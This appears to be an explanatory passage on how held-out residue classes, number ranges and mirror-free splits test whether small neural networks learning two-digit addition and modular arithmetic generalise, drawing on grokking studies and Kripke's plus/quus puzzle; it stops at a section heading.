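# Held-out residue classes and number ranges as tests of generalisation in small arithmetic tasks

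## What are these tests, and what do they hold out?

Held-out residue classes and held-out number ranges are two kinds of test for small neural networks that learn arithmetic. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the program's outputs match a set of worked examples. A network that answers all of these examples correctly may have learned to add, or it may only have stored the answers. Researchers therefore keep some problems out of training and score the network on them afterwards. In a residue or range test, they choose these problems by a rule about the numbers. For instance, they might hold out every problem with a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, or every problem with a number above 79.

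### Generated tasks and complete lists

In a generated arithmetic task, a short program produces both the problems and the answers. The researcher chooses an operation and a range of operands (the numbers it acts on, such as a and b in a+b), and the program can then go through every combination. For addition with whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 100 choices for a and 100 for b, which makes 10,000 sums, counting 12+30 and 30+12 separately. These 10,000 sums are the running example from here on.

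*Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) contrasts ordinary training data, which are a sample from an often unknown distribution, with algorithmic datasets, which are finite and contain every combination of inputs with its output. Because every problem in an algorithmic dataset is known, a researcher can state exactly which ones a network never saw in training.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks*, drew the running example's 10,000 sums as pictures and trained image classifiers to pick each answer from 199 labels, 0 to 198. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small language model on all 10,000 sums as text, then tested it on held-out three-digit sums, which lie outside the table. Shintani's main score is exact match, the share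 of problems answered with every digit correct.

### Remainders and residue classes

Dividing 17 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, and the number divided by, 7, is called the modulus. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and 24 all leave 3 when divided by 7, so they belong to the same residue class, also known as a congruence class. Mathematicians write a ≡ 3 (mod 7) to mean that a leaves 3 when divided by 7. *Prime Convolutional Model* (2025), which trains a network to identify a number's class, gives an equivalent definition in which two whole numbers share a class when the modulus divides their difference. For example, 24 and 10 share a class because their difference is 14, a multiple of 7.

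The number of residue classes equals the modulus. Modulus 2 gives two classes, the even and the odd numbers. Modulus 7 gives seven, which divide the numbers from 0 to 99 almost evenly. Since 100 = 14 × 7 + 2, the classes of 0 and 1 have 15 members each and the other five have 14.

Arithmetic modulo a number keeps only the remainder of each result, as a clock does with hours. Modulo 7, 5+4 is 2.

### How a number reaches the model

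Studies differ in how they encode numbers as input to the network, and the encoding affects what it means for a number to be "new".

An atomic token is a single indivisible symbol for a whole number. The network keeps a separate list of adjustable values, called an embedding, for each symbol. These lists usually start out random, so at first the symbol for 47 is no more closely related to the symbol for 48 than to the symbol for 5. The tokens therefore preserve very little of ordinary arithmetic. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* gives the example of addition modulo 6 and multiplication modulo 7, whose tables look different but are the same once the symbols are renamed. Nothing in the atomic tokens themselves distinguishes one table from the other. The tables match because each number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. Since 3² leaves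 2 and 3³ leaves 6, multiplying 2 by 6 modulo 7 amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3, and 3⁵ leaves 5, as does 12.

Digit tokens give the network one symbol per digit. Shintani pads numbers with zeros so that each digit has a fixed place, as in 49+07=056. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) uses base 100 instead of ten, so 247 becomes the two tokens 02 and 47, while any number up to 99 is a single token. The operands of the running example are therefore effectively indivisible, and only answers above 99 take more than one token.

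Commercial language models also differ in this way. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) report in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that PaLM, early Llama models and the Qwen family split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama versions and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. In the second group, every number in the running example, including the answers, is a single token.

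Finally, a number can enter the network as a real value, which places 47 next to 48 from the start. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) trains networks on real values between −5 and 5 and tests them on values between −20 and 20.

Some encodings mix these forms. Dutulescu and colleagues keep the usual tokens and put an extra token, computed from the number's value, in front of them. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, represent any number as a single token whose contents follow the bits of the number's binary floating-point form.

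### The baseline: a modular table and a random split

Much later work starts from the design that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used in *Grokking*. They took tables of operations on two symbols, most of them modulo the prime 97, and gave each of the 97 remainders its own single token, so the network had no access to decimal notation. In each run, they trained the network on a random fraction of the equations and tested it on the rest. They compare the task to a Sudoku, since the network has to fill in the blank cells of a partly filled table. The network was a small two-layer transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights excluding its embeddings.

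In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got almost all its training problems right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it needed close to a million steps to reach that level and showed hardly any improvement for the first 100,000. They named this late rise in test accuracy grokking.

Later studies use the same design with different numbers. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses addition modulo 113, with 30% of the 12,769 pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each number is entered as a one-hot vector, which has 113 entries, with a 1 in the number's place and 0 everywhere else. This is another way to write an atomic token. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) returns to modulus 97, drawing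 1,882 of the 9,409 addition pairs for training and leaving 7,527 for testing. In its reference run, training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000, and test accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000. Manir and Rupa kept the training share at 20% because this delay disappears with a larger share.

If a network fills in the blanks correctly, that is strong evidence that it has found some regularity. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, points out that a table with p rows, p columns and p possible values for each cell can be filled in p^(p²) ways, which is 19,683 for p = 3. Nearly all of these tables are random fillings, in which no network could do better than guess a missing cell.

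Unlike this baseline, the running example uses ordinary addition, so 60+70 is 130 rather than 33, its value modulo 97. That changes how often each answer comes up. In a table of addition modulo 97, every answer occurs 97 times. Among the running example's 10,000 sums, 99 occurs 100 times, while 0 and 198 occur once each. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, most of the errors were on very small and very large sums, which they attributed to the shortage of training pictures for those sums.

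### Four ways to divide the 10,000 sums

We can picture the sums as a square grid, with a row for each value of a and a column for each value of b.

A random split trains the network on 8,000 cells chosen at random, 80% of the total, and holds out the other 2,000. Researchers use it to test whether a network can solve new problems when it has seen their numbers in many others. The split usually separates some mirror pairs, the problems (a,b) and (b,a), which have the same answer, unless the researcher keeps each pair together, as *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) does in one of its set-ups.

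A residue split keeps out of training every problem whose operand or answer lies in a chosen residue class. Its purpose is to find out whether the operation extends to numbers missing from training when their neighbours on either side were present. Which numbers the rule applies to makes a large difference to the count:

- Barring a ≡ 3 (mod 7) removes the rows 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 94. That is 14 rows of 100 cells, or 1,400 problems. The 14 numbers still occur in training as b.
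- Barring the class for either operand removes 14 columns as well. Rows and columns cross in 14 × 14 = 196 cells, which must not count twice, so the total is 1,400 + 1,400 − 196 = 2,604.
- Barring it for the answer removes diagonals. Each a rules out one class of b. For the 28 values of a that leave 2 or 3, the class ruled out is one of the two with 15 members; for the other 72 it has 14. The total is 28 × 15 + 72 × 14 = 1,428.

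A range split trains a model on numbers in one interval and tests it on numbers outside that interval, to find out whether it can apply the operation beyond the training range. Training on 0 to 79 uses an 80 × 80 block of 6,400 problems and holds out an L-shaped border of 3,600. Only one operand is above 79 in 3,200 of the held-out problems, and both are in the other 400.

| Split | Training problems | Held-out problems | Missing from training |
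|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | scattered problems |
| Residue, a only | 8,600 | 1,400 | 14 numbers as a |
| Residue, either operand | 7,396 | 2,604 | 14 numbers as a or b |
| Residue, answer | 8,572 | 1,428 | 28 of the 199 answers |
| Range, 0 to 79 | 6,400 | 3,600 | 20 numbers as a or b; the answers 159 to 198 |

An unconstrained test set draws from all 10,000 sums, whichever of these restrictions applied to training. Researchers use it to learn how the network does on the task as a whole. Its mix of permitted and excluded cases makes the score harder to interpret. After the range split, for example, 1,000 such problems would include about 640 permitted cases and 360 excluded ones.

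How much a hold-out rule removes from training depends on how numbers are encoded. Suppose the rule excludes numbers that leave remainder 3 on division by 7, such as 45, from both operand positions. If each number is a single token, the token for 45 never appears as an operand in training, although it still appears as an answer, for instance to 20+25. If numbers are split into digits, 45 is a 4 followed by a 5, and both digits appear in those positions many times in training, as in 44 and 35. If numbers are encoded as real values, 45 lies between 44 and 46, which are both still allowed as operands.

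The oldest residue split in this literature shows the opposite case, in which a single digit identifies the held-out class. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, asked what a learner should answer for 7 after seeing the pairs 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 6 and 6, 8 and 8. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) describes a concrete version in which a network learns to copy the even numbers up to 30, written in five binary digits, and is tested on the odd ones. The modulus is 2, so the last binary digit is 0 throughout training and 1 throughout the test. With modulus 7 in decimal, no single digit identifies the held-out class. The 14 held-out numbers include every final digit from 0 to 9, and the remaining numbers still contain every digit in both places.

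Holding out a range of numbers can remove a digit from one position entirely. For example, training on 0 to 79 leaves no operand with 8 or 9 in the tens place. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they held out numbers in the middle of the range. Their networks performed well when 33 to 37 and 62 to 68 were missing, but performance collapsed when 60 to 69 were missing. They attribute this to the lack of training pictures with a 6 in the tens place.

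### Support shift and density shift

The support of a random process is the set of things it can produce. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) give the general definition that a point belongs to the support if every region around it has a probability above zero. For a finite list of problems, this means that a problem belongs to the support if it has some chance of coming up.

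A density shift changes how often problems occur without adding new ones. Suppose the training program chooses between one-digit and two-digit numbers with equal probability, separately for each operand, and then picks a number of that length. Sums of two one-digit numbers make up a quarter of the training problems, though they are only 100 of the 10,000 possible sums. They make up 1% of a test drawn evenly from all 10,000, but every problem in that test could have appeared in training.

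In a support shift, the test includes inputs that could never have appeared in training. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), which makes the same distinction under the names in-support and out-of-support, gives the example of a dog classifier trained only on daytime photographs and tested on photographs taken at night. The problems excluded by a residue or range split are also out-of-support. Chen and Xia prove that the training distribution does not determine the answers in such a region, so the training examples alone did not determine what a network does there.

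An unconstrained test set combines the two shifts. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) lists four ways training and test support can relate, and an unconstrained set is the case where the test support is wider. The paper's method has to estimate which test inputs lie inside the training support, but in arithmetic we can check this exactly with a remainder or a comparison with 79.

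Researchers call test data in-distribution when they come from the process that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise, so both kinds of shift count as out-of-distribution. A random split involves neither. Its 2,000 test problems are absent from the training set, but each had the same 80% chance of being placed there as any other problem, and a distribution's support includes every problem the process can produce, even those it didn't happen to produce. This includes 0+0, the only problem with the answer 0. In one in five random splits, it falls in the test set and the network trains with no examples of that answer.

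## What does a random split already show?

A high score on the 2,000 sums held out by a random split rules out simple recall, but a model can achieve it without having learned to add in general. Many of the held-out sums also appear in training with the operands swapped. If the model reads numbers digit by digit, each column of a held-out sum almost certainly appears in some training sum too.

### Sums seen the other way round

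Suppose a network has stored the 8,000 training sums of an 80% random split and has learned only that a+b equals b+a. For the test sum 30+12, it can look up the mirror sum, 12+30, which has an 80% chance of being in the training set. Only the 100 doubles, such as 12+12, have no mirror. On average, 1,584 of the 2,000 test sums have a mirror in training, so this network would score 79% without being able to add. The other 416 sums are a much better test. A network with an overall score of 90% might have correctly answered all 1,584 mirrored sums and only 216 of the remaining 416, which is 52%.

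The effect shrinks as the training set does, but it does not disappear. If half of all ordered pairs are in training, the mirror of a held-out problem has an even chance of being in training. Both orders of an unordered pair land in the test set a quarter of the time, so training on half of the problems covers about 75% of the unordered pairs.

The best-known run by Power and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it used division, and a/b and b/a usually have different answers. Later work on grokking most often uses addition, which has the difficulty because a + b and b + a are always equal.

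Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, built a learner that only memorises training problems and recognises them when a and b are swapped. They used a kernel machine rather than a neural network. A kernel machine answers a new problem by comparing it with the training problems, and theirs also learns which input features should count in the comparison. They started it with features that encode only the swap of a and b, then trained it on a random half of the addition table modulo 29. On the other half, it correctly answered all the problems whose mirror (b + a for a + b) was in training, and no others. In a split like this, about 48% of the test problems have a mirror in training, so a learner can score roughly 48% from commutativity alone.

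Neural networks also get mirrored problems right early. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition and scored held-out problems whose mirror was in the training set separately from the rest. With modulus 113 and a random 20% of the table for training, the typical network fitted all its training problems within about 200 updates. At that point, it got 28% of the mirrored problems right but only 0.06% of the others, below the 0.9% expected from guessing. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan attribute this to the shared token embedding. The symbol for 12 has the same embedding in either operand position, so the inputs for 12+30 and 30+12 differ only in their position information.

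The gap was wider still at modulus 61, with 33% of the table in training. In eight of ten runs, the network got 90% of the mirrored problems right within 520 updates. The median run took about 5,400 updates to reach 90% on the rest.

### Keeping both orders on the same side

A mirror-free split removes this shortcut by putting (a,b) and (b,a) on the same side, so no test problem has its mirror in training. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* compared such a split with an ordinary random one for addition modulo 97, using the same transformer, training settings and number of training problems (half of the 9,409). The network grokked with the random split. With the mirror-free split, its test accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 passes over the training data, in ten runs with different seeds and splits.

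The two training sets are the same size, but the random half contains more different sums. The table has 4,753 unordered pairs. A random half includes at least one order of about 3,540 of them, while a mirror-free half includes only about 2,380, nearly all in both orders. The paper's symmetry-aware coverage, the share of unordered pairs with at least one order in training, is 0.747 for the random half and 0.500 for the mirror-free half.

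The researchers then varied coverage in two series of experiments. In the first, they kept the training set at half the table but lowered the share of mirror pairs that stay together. Grokking returned gradually. It was still incomplete when 70% of the pairs stayed together (a coverage of 0.648) and clear at 60% (0.680). In the second, they shrank an ordinary random training set. Grokking was clear with 45% of the table (0.695) and incomplete with 40% (0.637). Grokking thus became clear at about the same coverage in both series, although their training sets differed in size. The match may be even closer than the paper reports, because the calculation that reproduces its other figures gives 0.698 rather than 0.680 for the 60% case.

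The paper's title refers to its broader explanation of grokking. For any set of problems, some weight values give the network a low loss, the error measure that training reduces. The researchers argue that grokking occurs when the region of low-loss weights for the training problems only partly overlaps the region for the test problems, so that training reaches the first region early and the overlap much later. On this view, a mirror-free half carries too little information for training to reach the overlap. Nobody can measure these regions directly in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, so the researchers infer their shape from the results of training under many different settings. The evidence from the splits does not depend on this explanation.

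The failed runs also cast doubt on two internal signs that earlier researchers had linked to grokking, because both appeared in these runs. The training loss spiked repeatedly, and the network's weights became concentrated on a few Fourier frequencies, or regular wave patterns over the numbers. This concentration was weaker than in a network that had grokked, but it still suggested slight progress when test accuracy did not improve.

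Kumar and Sankaranarayanan compared training sets of different sizes at modulus 61. The mirror-free split trained on 55% of the 3,721 problems and the random split on 33%. The two sets contain nearly the same number of distinct unordered pairs, with 1,038 to 1,043 in the mirror-free set and 1,021 to 1,039 in the random one. A random 33% misses both orders of a pair with probability 0.67², or about 0.45, so it covers about 55% of the unordered pairs, as does a mirror-free 55%. They point out this match, which means their comparison holds coverage almost constant.

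With coverage matched, the network learned the task under both splits. Its accuracy on unmirrored problems reached 10% after about 1,900 updates with the mirror-free split and 1,800 with the random one. It then took until 7,600 updates to reach 90% with the mirror-free split, compared with 5,400 with the random one. Final accuracy was similar, at 99.0% to 99.7% for the mirror-free runs and 99.4% to 99.9% for the random runs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also tried a mirror-free split with only 33% of the table, which has as many training problems as the random split but only 622 distinct pairs. Their single run with this split did not generalise within 15,000 updates. They conclude that the number of distinct unordered pairs appears to determine when test accuracy starts to rise. That number does not explain why accuracy rose more slowly without mirrors.

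| Study | Split | Share of table in training | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, modulus 97 | Random | 50% | 0.747 | groks |
| | Random | 45% | 0.695 | groks |
| | 60% of mirror pairs together | 50% | 0.680 | groks |
| | 70% of mirror pairs together | 50% | 0.648 | incomplete |
| | Random | 40% | 0.637 | incomplete |
| | Mirror-free | 50% | 0.500 | stays low |
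| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, modulus 61 | Random | 33% | about 0.55 | generalises |
| | Mirror-free | 55% | about 0.55 | generalises |
| | Mirror-free | 33% | about 0.33 | fails (one run) |

Coverage explains most of the pattern within each study, but it does not fully explain the differences between studies. A coverage of 0.55 was enough at modulus 61, but 0.648 was not quite enough at modulus 97. The modulus alone cannot explain this. Manir and Rupa's network passed 99% at modulus 97 after training on a random 20% of the table, which covers about 0.36 of the unordered pairs. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's own runs, smaller coverages sufficed at larger moduli. They trained on 25% of the table at modulus 89, 20% at 113 and 16% at 149 (coverages of about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.29), and every run ended above 99%.

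There is therefore no general threshold, and the training method probably matters a good deal. The network that failed at modulus 97 was trained without weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used weight decay and a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The two studies also used different moduli, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible for the different results.

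Mirror-free training could also fail for a reason other than low coverage. The training set stays the same when a and b are swapped in every problem, so a learner might learn that symmetry and nothing else. Tomàs and colleagues found a failure of this kind in their kernel machines. They trained one on every sum modulo 61 except the 61 doubles (a + a), and it got none of the doubles right. When they moved a single random problem from the training set to the test set, leaving its mirror without a partner, the score rose to 98%. Moving problems out together with their mirrors did not help, however many they moved. A second type of kernel behaved similarly but needed about 200 random removals to reach 91%. Low coverage cannot explain these failures, because the training sets that worked were smaller.

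The transformers at modulus 61 learned the task even though their mirror-free training set was just as symmetric. For neural networks, the number of distinct sums therefore seems to be the better explanation. If so, the network that failed on a mirror-free half of the table modulo 97 should succeed on a mirror-free split with about 70% of the table in training.

Commutativity is only part of what a network needs. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, also tracked associativity, the rule that (x+y)+z equals x+(y+z). Associativity yields answers that commutativity cannot. For example, 12+30=42, 42+5=47 and 30+5=35 together imply that 12+35=47. To measure how well a network had learned the two properties, Hwang and Park compared its predictions for sums that should agree. Networks first fitted their training problems, and the disagreement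 then fell as test accuracy rose. Across 20 runs per task, a characteristic level of disagreement largely separated the runs that reached perfect test accuracy from those that did not.

Hwang and Park also added a penalty for violating these properties, and the networks generalised sooner. This suggests that acquiring the properties helps produce the rise in accuracy. Hwang and Park propose that networks learn commutativity from mirror pairs in the training data. But examples of commutativity were evidently not enough in the mirror-free runs at modulus 97, where nearly every training sum appeared in both orders and the network still could not answer new ones.

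### Single-column rules

When a model reads numbers as digits, a sum can be new even though each of its columns is familiar. In 47+38, for example, the units column is 7+8, which gives 5 and carries 1, as in 17+28. The tens column is 4+3 plus the carried 1, which gives 8, as in 46+39. Anyone who has seen those two sums worked out can assemble the answer 85 without having seen 47+38.

As a baseline, Shintani wrote a lookup-table program that answers sums in this way. It collects single-column rules from the training sums. Each rule links two digits and an incoming carry to an output digit and an outgoing carry. For a test sum, the program looks up the units column, then passes the carry to the tens column and looks that up. It fails if a rule it needs never appeared in the training sums. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible rules, and the 10,000 two-digit sums include them all.

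A random split almost never removes a rule from the training set. Each rule for the units column occurs in 100 of the 10,000 sums, and each rule for the tens column occurs in 55 if it has no incoming carry and 45 if it has one. A random 80% split loses a particular one of the rarest rules only if all 45 of its sums fall in the test set, and the chance of that is below 1 in 10³¹. The program needs at most 300 entries, 100 for the units column and 200 for the tens, to answer all 10,000 sums.

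Shintani compared the random split with four splits that hold out sums according to their structure. A second version of the program also uses commutativity, so it can apply the rule for 7+8 when the rule for 8+7 is missing.

| Split | Missing from training | Lookup | Lookup with commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80/20 | nothing | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Units-pair | some pairs of units digits | 0.000 | 0.850 |
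| Tens-carry | some combinations of tens digits and carry | 0.000 | 0.701 |
| Carry-chain | carrying through successive columns | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordered commutativity | one order of each sum | 0.091 | 1.000 |

The lookup scores 1.000 on the random split and 0.000 on the units-pair, tens-carry and carry-chain splits. Using commutativity recovers 85% of the units-pair test, because most of the missing digit pairs still occur in training in reverse order. It recovers none of the carry-chain test, because swapping the operands does not change which columns carry, so a split that holds out a sum for its carries also holds out the swapped sum.

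The 0.091 in the last row fits a split that trains on sums with a no larger than b and tests on the 4,950 sums with a larger than b. In most of those test sums, the first operand has the larger tens digit, which never happens in training. The other 450 have equal tens digits, and 450 out of 4,950 is 0.091. The figure also implies that the program keeps a separate table for each column. With a shared table, it could have applied a rule learned in the units column, such as 5+2=7, to the tens column, and the score would have been higher.

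The lookup program's scores do not show that a network solves a random split in the same way. The program has column addition built in, including the order of the columns and how to pass the carry, and it takes only the digit rules from the training data. A network has to learn both the procedure and the rules. Even with every rule in its training data, the best of Shintani's language models answered only 92.0% of two-digit sums correctly.

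Column addition is a sound method that schools teach, and a network that used it would add two-digit numbers correctly. But a random split leaves every column rule in the training data, so the test cannot show whether a network could work out a missing rule.

### What a high score does establish

In a random 80% split of the running example, each number appears as the first operand in about 80 training sums and as the second operand in about 80 more. A network that only memorised these sums and recognised them with the operands swapped would score 79% on the test sums. A score well above that is good evidence that the network can combine familiar numbers in new pairs.

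With a smaller training set, the evidence can be very strong. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks at modulus 113 on a fifth of the table, and by the end of training the networks answered at least 99.9% of all held-out problems correctly. About four-fifths of those problems had no mirror in training. Even if every error fell among them, the networks got more than 99.8% of the unmirrored problems right, with 113 possible answers to each. Networks that only stored the training problems and swapped their operands could not produce that result, so these networks must have found some wider regularity.

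Scoring the unmirrored test problems separately (those whose swapped version, b + a for a + b, is not in the training set) makes a random split more informative without changing the training set. A mirror-free split also keeps swapped versions of training problems from inflating the score, but its training set covers fewer unordered pairs. In the running example, a random 80% covers about 96% of the pairs and a mirror-free 80% covers only 80%, so a lower score on the mirror-free split might partly reflect this smaller coverage.

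For models that read digits, a high score shows that the network can apply familiar column rules in new combinations, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar digit pair. The score also doesn't show how a network would handle an unfamiliar whole number, whatever the encoding, because a random split of this size almost certainly puts every number in at least one training example.

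## What decides a model's answers where it saw no examples?

Suppose a network trains on the running example without the 14 rows in which a leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and learns to answer all 8,600 training sums correctly. Each of the other 1,400 cells has 199 possible answers, so there are 199^1400 ways to fill them in. All of these are consistent with the training data, but only one gives the correct sum in every cell. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The network's answers in the missing rows also depend on its design, the encoding of the numbers, its random starting weights and the training procedure.

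### Plus and quus

A famous philosophical puzzle about underdetermination also uses addition. It comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68+57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that nothing in the person's past sums shows that "plus" stood for addition rather than for another operation, quus:

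x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68+57 is 125 in arithmetic but asks, as *Machines of Meaning* (2024) puts it, whether the speaker meant plus or quus by the sign + in the past. In the running example, a range split that trains on 0 to 56 uses 3,249 sums. Plus and quus agree on all of these and disagree on the other 6,751.

Barman and colleagues compare a model's training data to the speaker's past sums. They argue that a good score on out-of-distribution problems does not show that the model has learned the rule, because the test only adds more cases to a finite record.

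One objection is that a trained model has a disposition to add, which covers new sums as well as old ones. Barman and colleagues reply that the model's past answers also fit a disposition to compute quus, a function that matches addition on the old sums but differs on some new ones. Another objection appeals to inductive bias, a learner's preference for some fits over others before it sees any data. Barman and colleagues accept that a designer can build in a bias towards the right rule, but they don't think this gives the model a general ability to pick up new rules.

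A third objection comes from the theory of learning in the limit, where a learner sees more and more examples and may revise its guess. The learner can learn a claim such as "all the numbers in this list are positive" by assuming it is true until a counterexample appears, which takes at most one revision. Barman and colleagues reply that this assumes the words keep their meaning as the list grows, which the sceptic disputes.

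*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) describes Kripke's own answer as resting on communal agreement and shared standards of correction. On this view, 125 is right because it survives correction by other speakers. Barman and colleagues point out that a model under test faces a benchmark with a fixed list of judgements rather than a continuing practice of correction. They add that the practice determines which answer is correct but does not explain what ability produces it.

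### Addition with longer numbers

In their experiments, Barman and colleagues trained existing language models further on 50,000 addition problems with operands up to a set number of digits, then tested them on longer operands and counted only exact matches as correct. Some versions had extra structure. The "number features" version added information computed from each number's value to its tokens, and its training encouraged the model to track features such as columns and carries. The "column positions" version marked each digit's column for the model.

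| Model and longest training operand | Added structure | Training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | none | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| | column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | none | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
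| | number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The column markers contain no instructions for carrying, yet they raised Qwen's score on the longest sums from 0% to 34.2%. Barman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to inductive bias. The result fits well with underdetermination, since the same kind of training sums led to very different answers on longer numbers once the design changed.

They also fitted linear probes to Llama-3.2-1B. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted after training, that estimates a quantity from the network's internal activity. These probes estimated remainders from the activity just before the model answers. In the version without added structure, the probe's estimate of the last digit (the remainder on division by 10) was correct in 87.0% of cases for a and 98.1% for b, but only 12.7% for the sum, where guessing gives 10%. With number features, the figure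 for the sum rose to 84.8%. Accuracy also rose from 25.4% to 95.8% for the sum's remainder on division by 5, and from 62.5% to 100% for its remainder on division by 2. But the model's score on sums three or four digits longer than those in training rose only from 0.0% to 0.1%.

Barman and colleagues conclude from this only that better internal access to numerical information is not enough for reliable extension to longer operands. They acknowledge that longer operands test two abilities at once, representing the numbers and adding them, and that the probes do not fully separate the two. The probes also used operands from 0 to 999, far inside this model's training range, so they did not test whether the sum's last digit was still readable when the operands had 18 digits.

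### Proof and evidence

Barman and colleagues distinguish Kripke's argument from the general doubt about induction associated with David Hume, because Kripke challenges the idea that past use fixes meaning. In generated arithmetic, the program that writes the problems also determines which answers are correct, so that part of the puzzle is easy to resolve. This leaves the factual question of what the network will output. Only one premise of Kripke's argument still applies to that question, that a finite set of examples fits many rules, and it applies equally to every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

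If that premise made test scores worthless, it would also undermine Barman and colleagues' own experiments. Without added structure, Qwen3-0.6B got every sum with 21 to 24 digits wrong. That result is compatible with a model that adds perfectly from 25 digits on, but such a model is much less plausible than one that keeps failing. The argument therefore shows that a finite test isn't proof, though it can still be evidence.

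The strength of the evidence depends partly on which rival rules the test eliminates. Correct answers on numbers from 57 to 99 rule out quus, but not a variant that departs from addition at 100. In a finite table, the researcher can test every sum. If a network always gives the same answer to the same problem and gets all 10,000 sums right, no rule that differs from addition within the table fits its answers. The sceptic can still ask how the network would answer for larger numbers, or what procedure produces its answers.

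Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode switched off, a step-by-step rule for column addition and told it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of them. In one case it wrote a wrong digit at nearly every step and still gave the correct sum.

Correct answers on some of the missing rows are evidence about the rest only if some ways of filling those rows are more likely than others. If all 199^1400 ways were equally likely, 700 correct answers would give no information about the other 700. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, for tests that vary something training held constant. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, any two functions that fit the training data have the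 same average error over all the target functions that also fit that data. A learner can do better than this average only if its inductive bias suits the task.

### The lowest-degree fit

To find out what bias training has, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a deliberately simple setting in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, first published in 2023. The inputs are strings of bits, written as +1 and −1. The researchers train a network on all inputs outside some region until it fits them perfectly, then score it inside the region. Because the training data includes every input outside the region, the score depends only on which of the many perfect fits training reaches.

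Every function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, so x₁ has degree 1 and x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3. When training leaves out a region, many sums fit the remaining data. The minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, with ties broken by the same measure at the next degree down, and so on. For example, if x₁ is always +1 in training, the target x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ has the minimum-degree interpolator x₂ + x₃x₄.

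The task in the running example is to label a+b as even (+1) or odd (−1). Both a and b are seven-bit binary numbers, with the bit 0 coded as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. Their last bits, a₀ and b₀, are +1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one, so the right answer is the product a₀·b₀. For 3+5, both last bits are −1 and their product is +1, which is correct because 8 is even.

If training uses only the 5,000 sums with even a, a₀ is always +1, so a₀·b₀ and b₀ are equal, and b₀ has the lower degree. A network that learns b₀ alone makes no mistakes in training. On the 5,000 sums with odd a, the right answer is −b₀, so the network is wrong every time. Its score of 0%, where random guessing would score 50%, shows that it has learned a definite rule that is wrong for odd a.

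Other fits would give other scores. For example, a learner that minimised the sum of squared coefficients regardless of degree would fit ½b₀ + ½a₀b₀, which equals 0 for odd a, halfway between the two answers.

The score also depends on the question. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test in which one bit stays fixed during training. It showed that if the network learns the low-degree fit, its error equals the bit's Boolean influence, the probability that flipping the bit changes the right answer. For the parity of a+b, flipping a₀ always changes the answer. If the same numbers are held out but the question is whether a+b is above 99, moving from an even a to the next odd number changes the answer in only 50 of 5,000 cases, so a network that ignored a₀ would get 99% of the held-out problems right.

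### What is proved, and for which models

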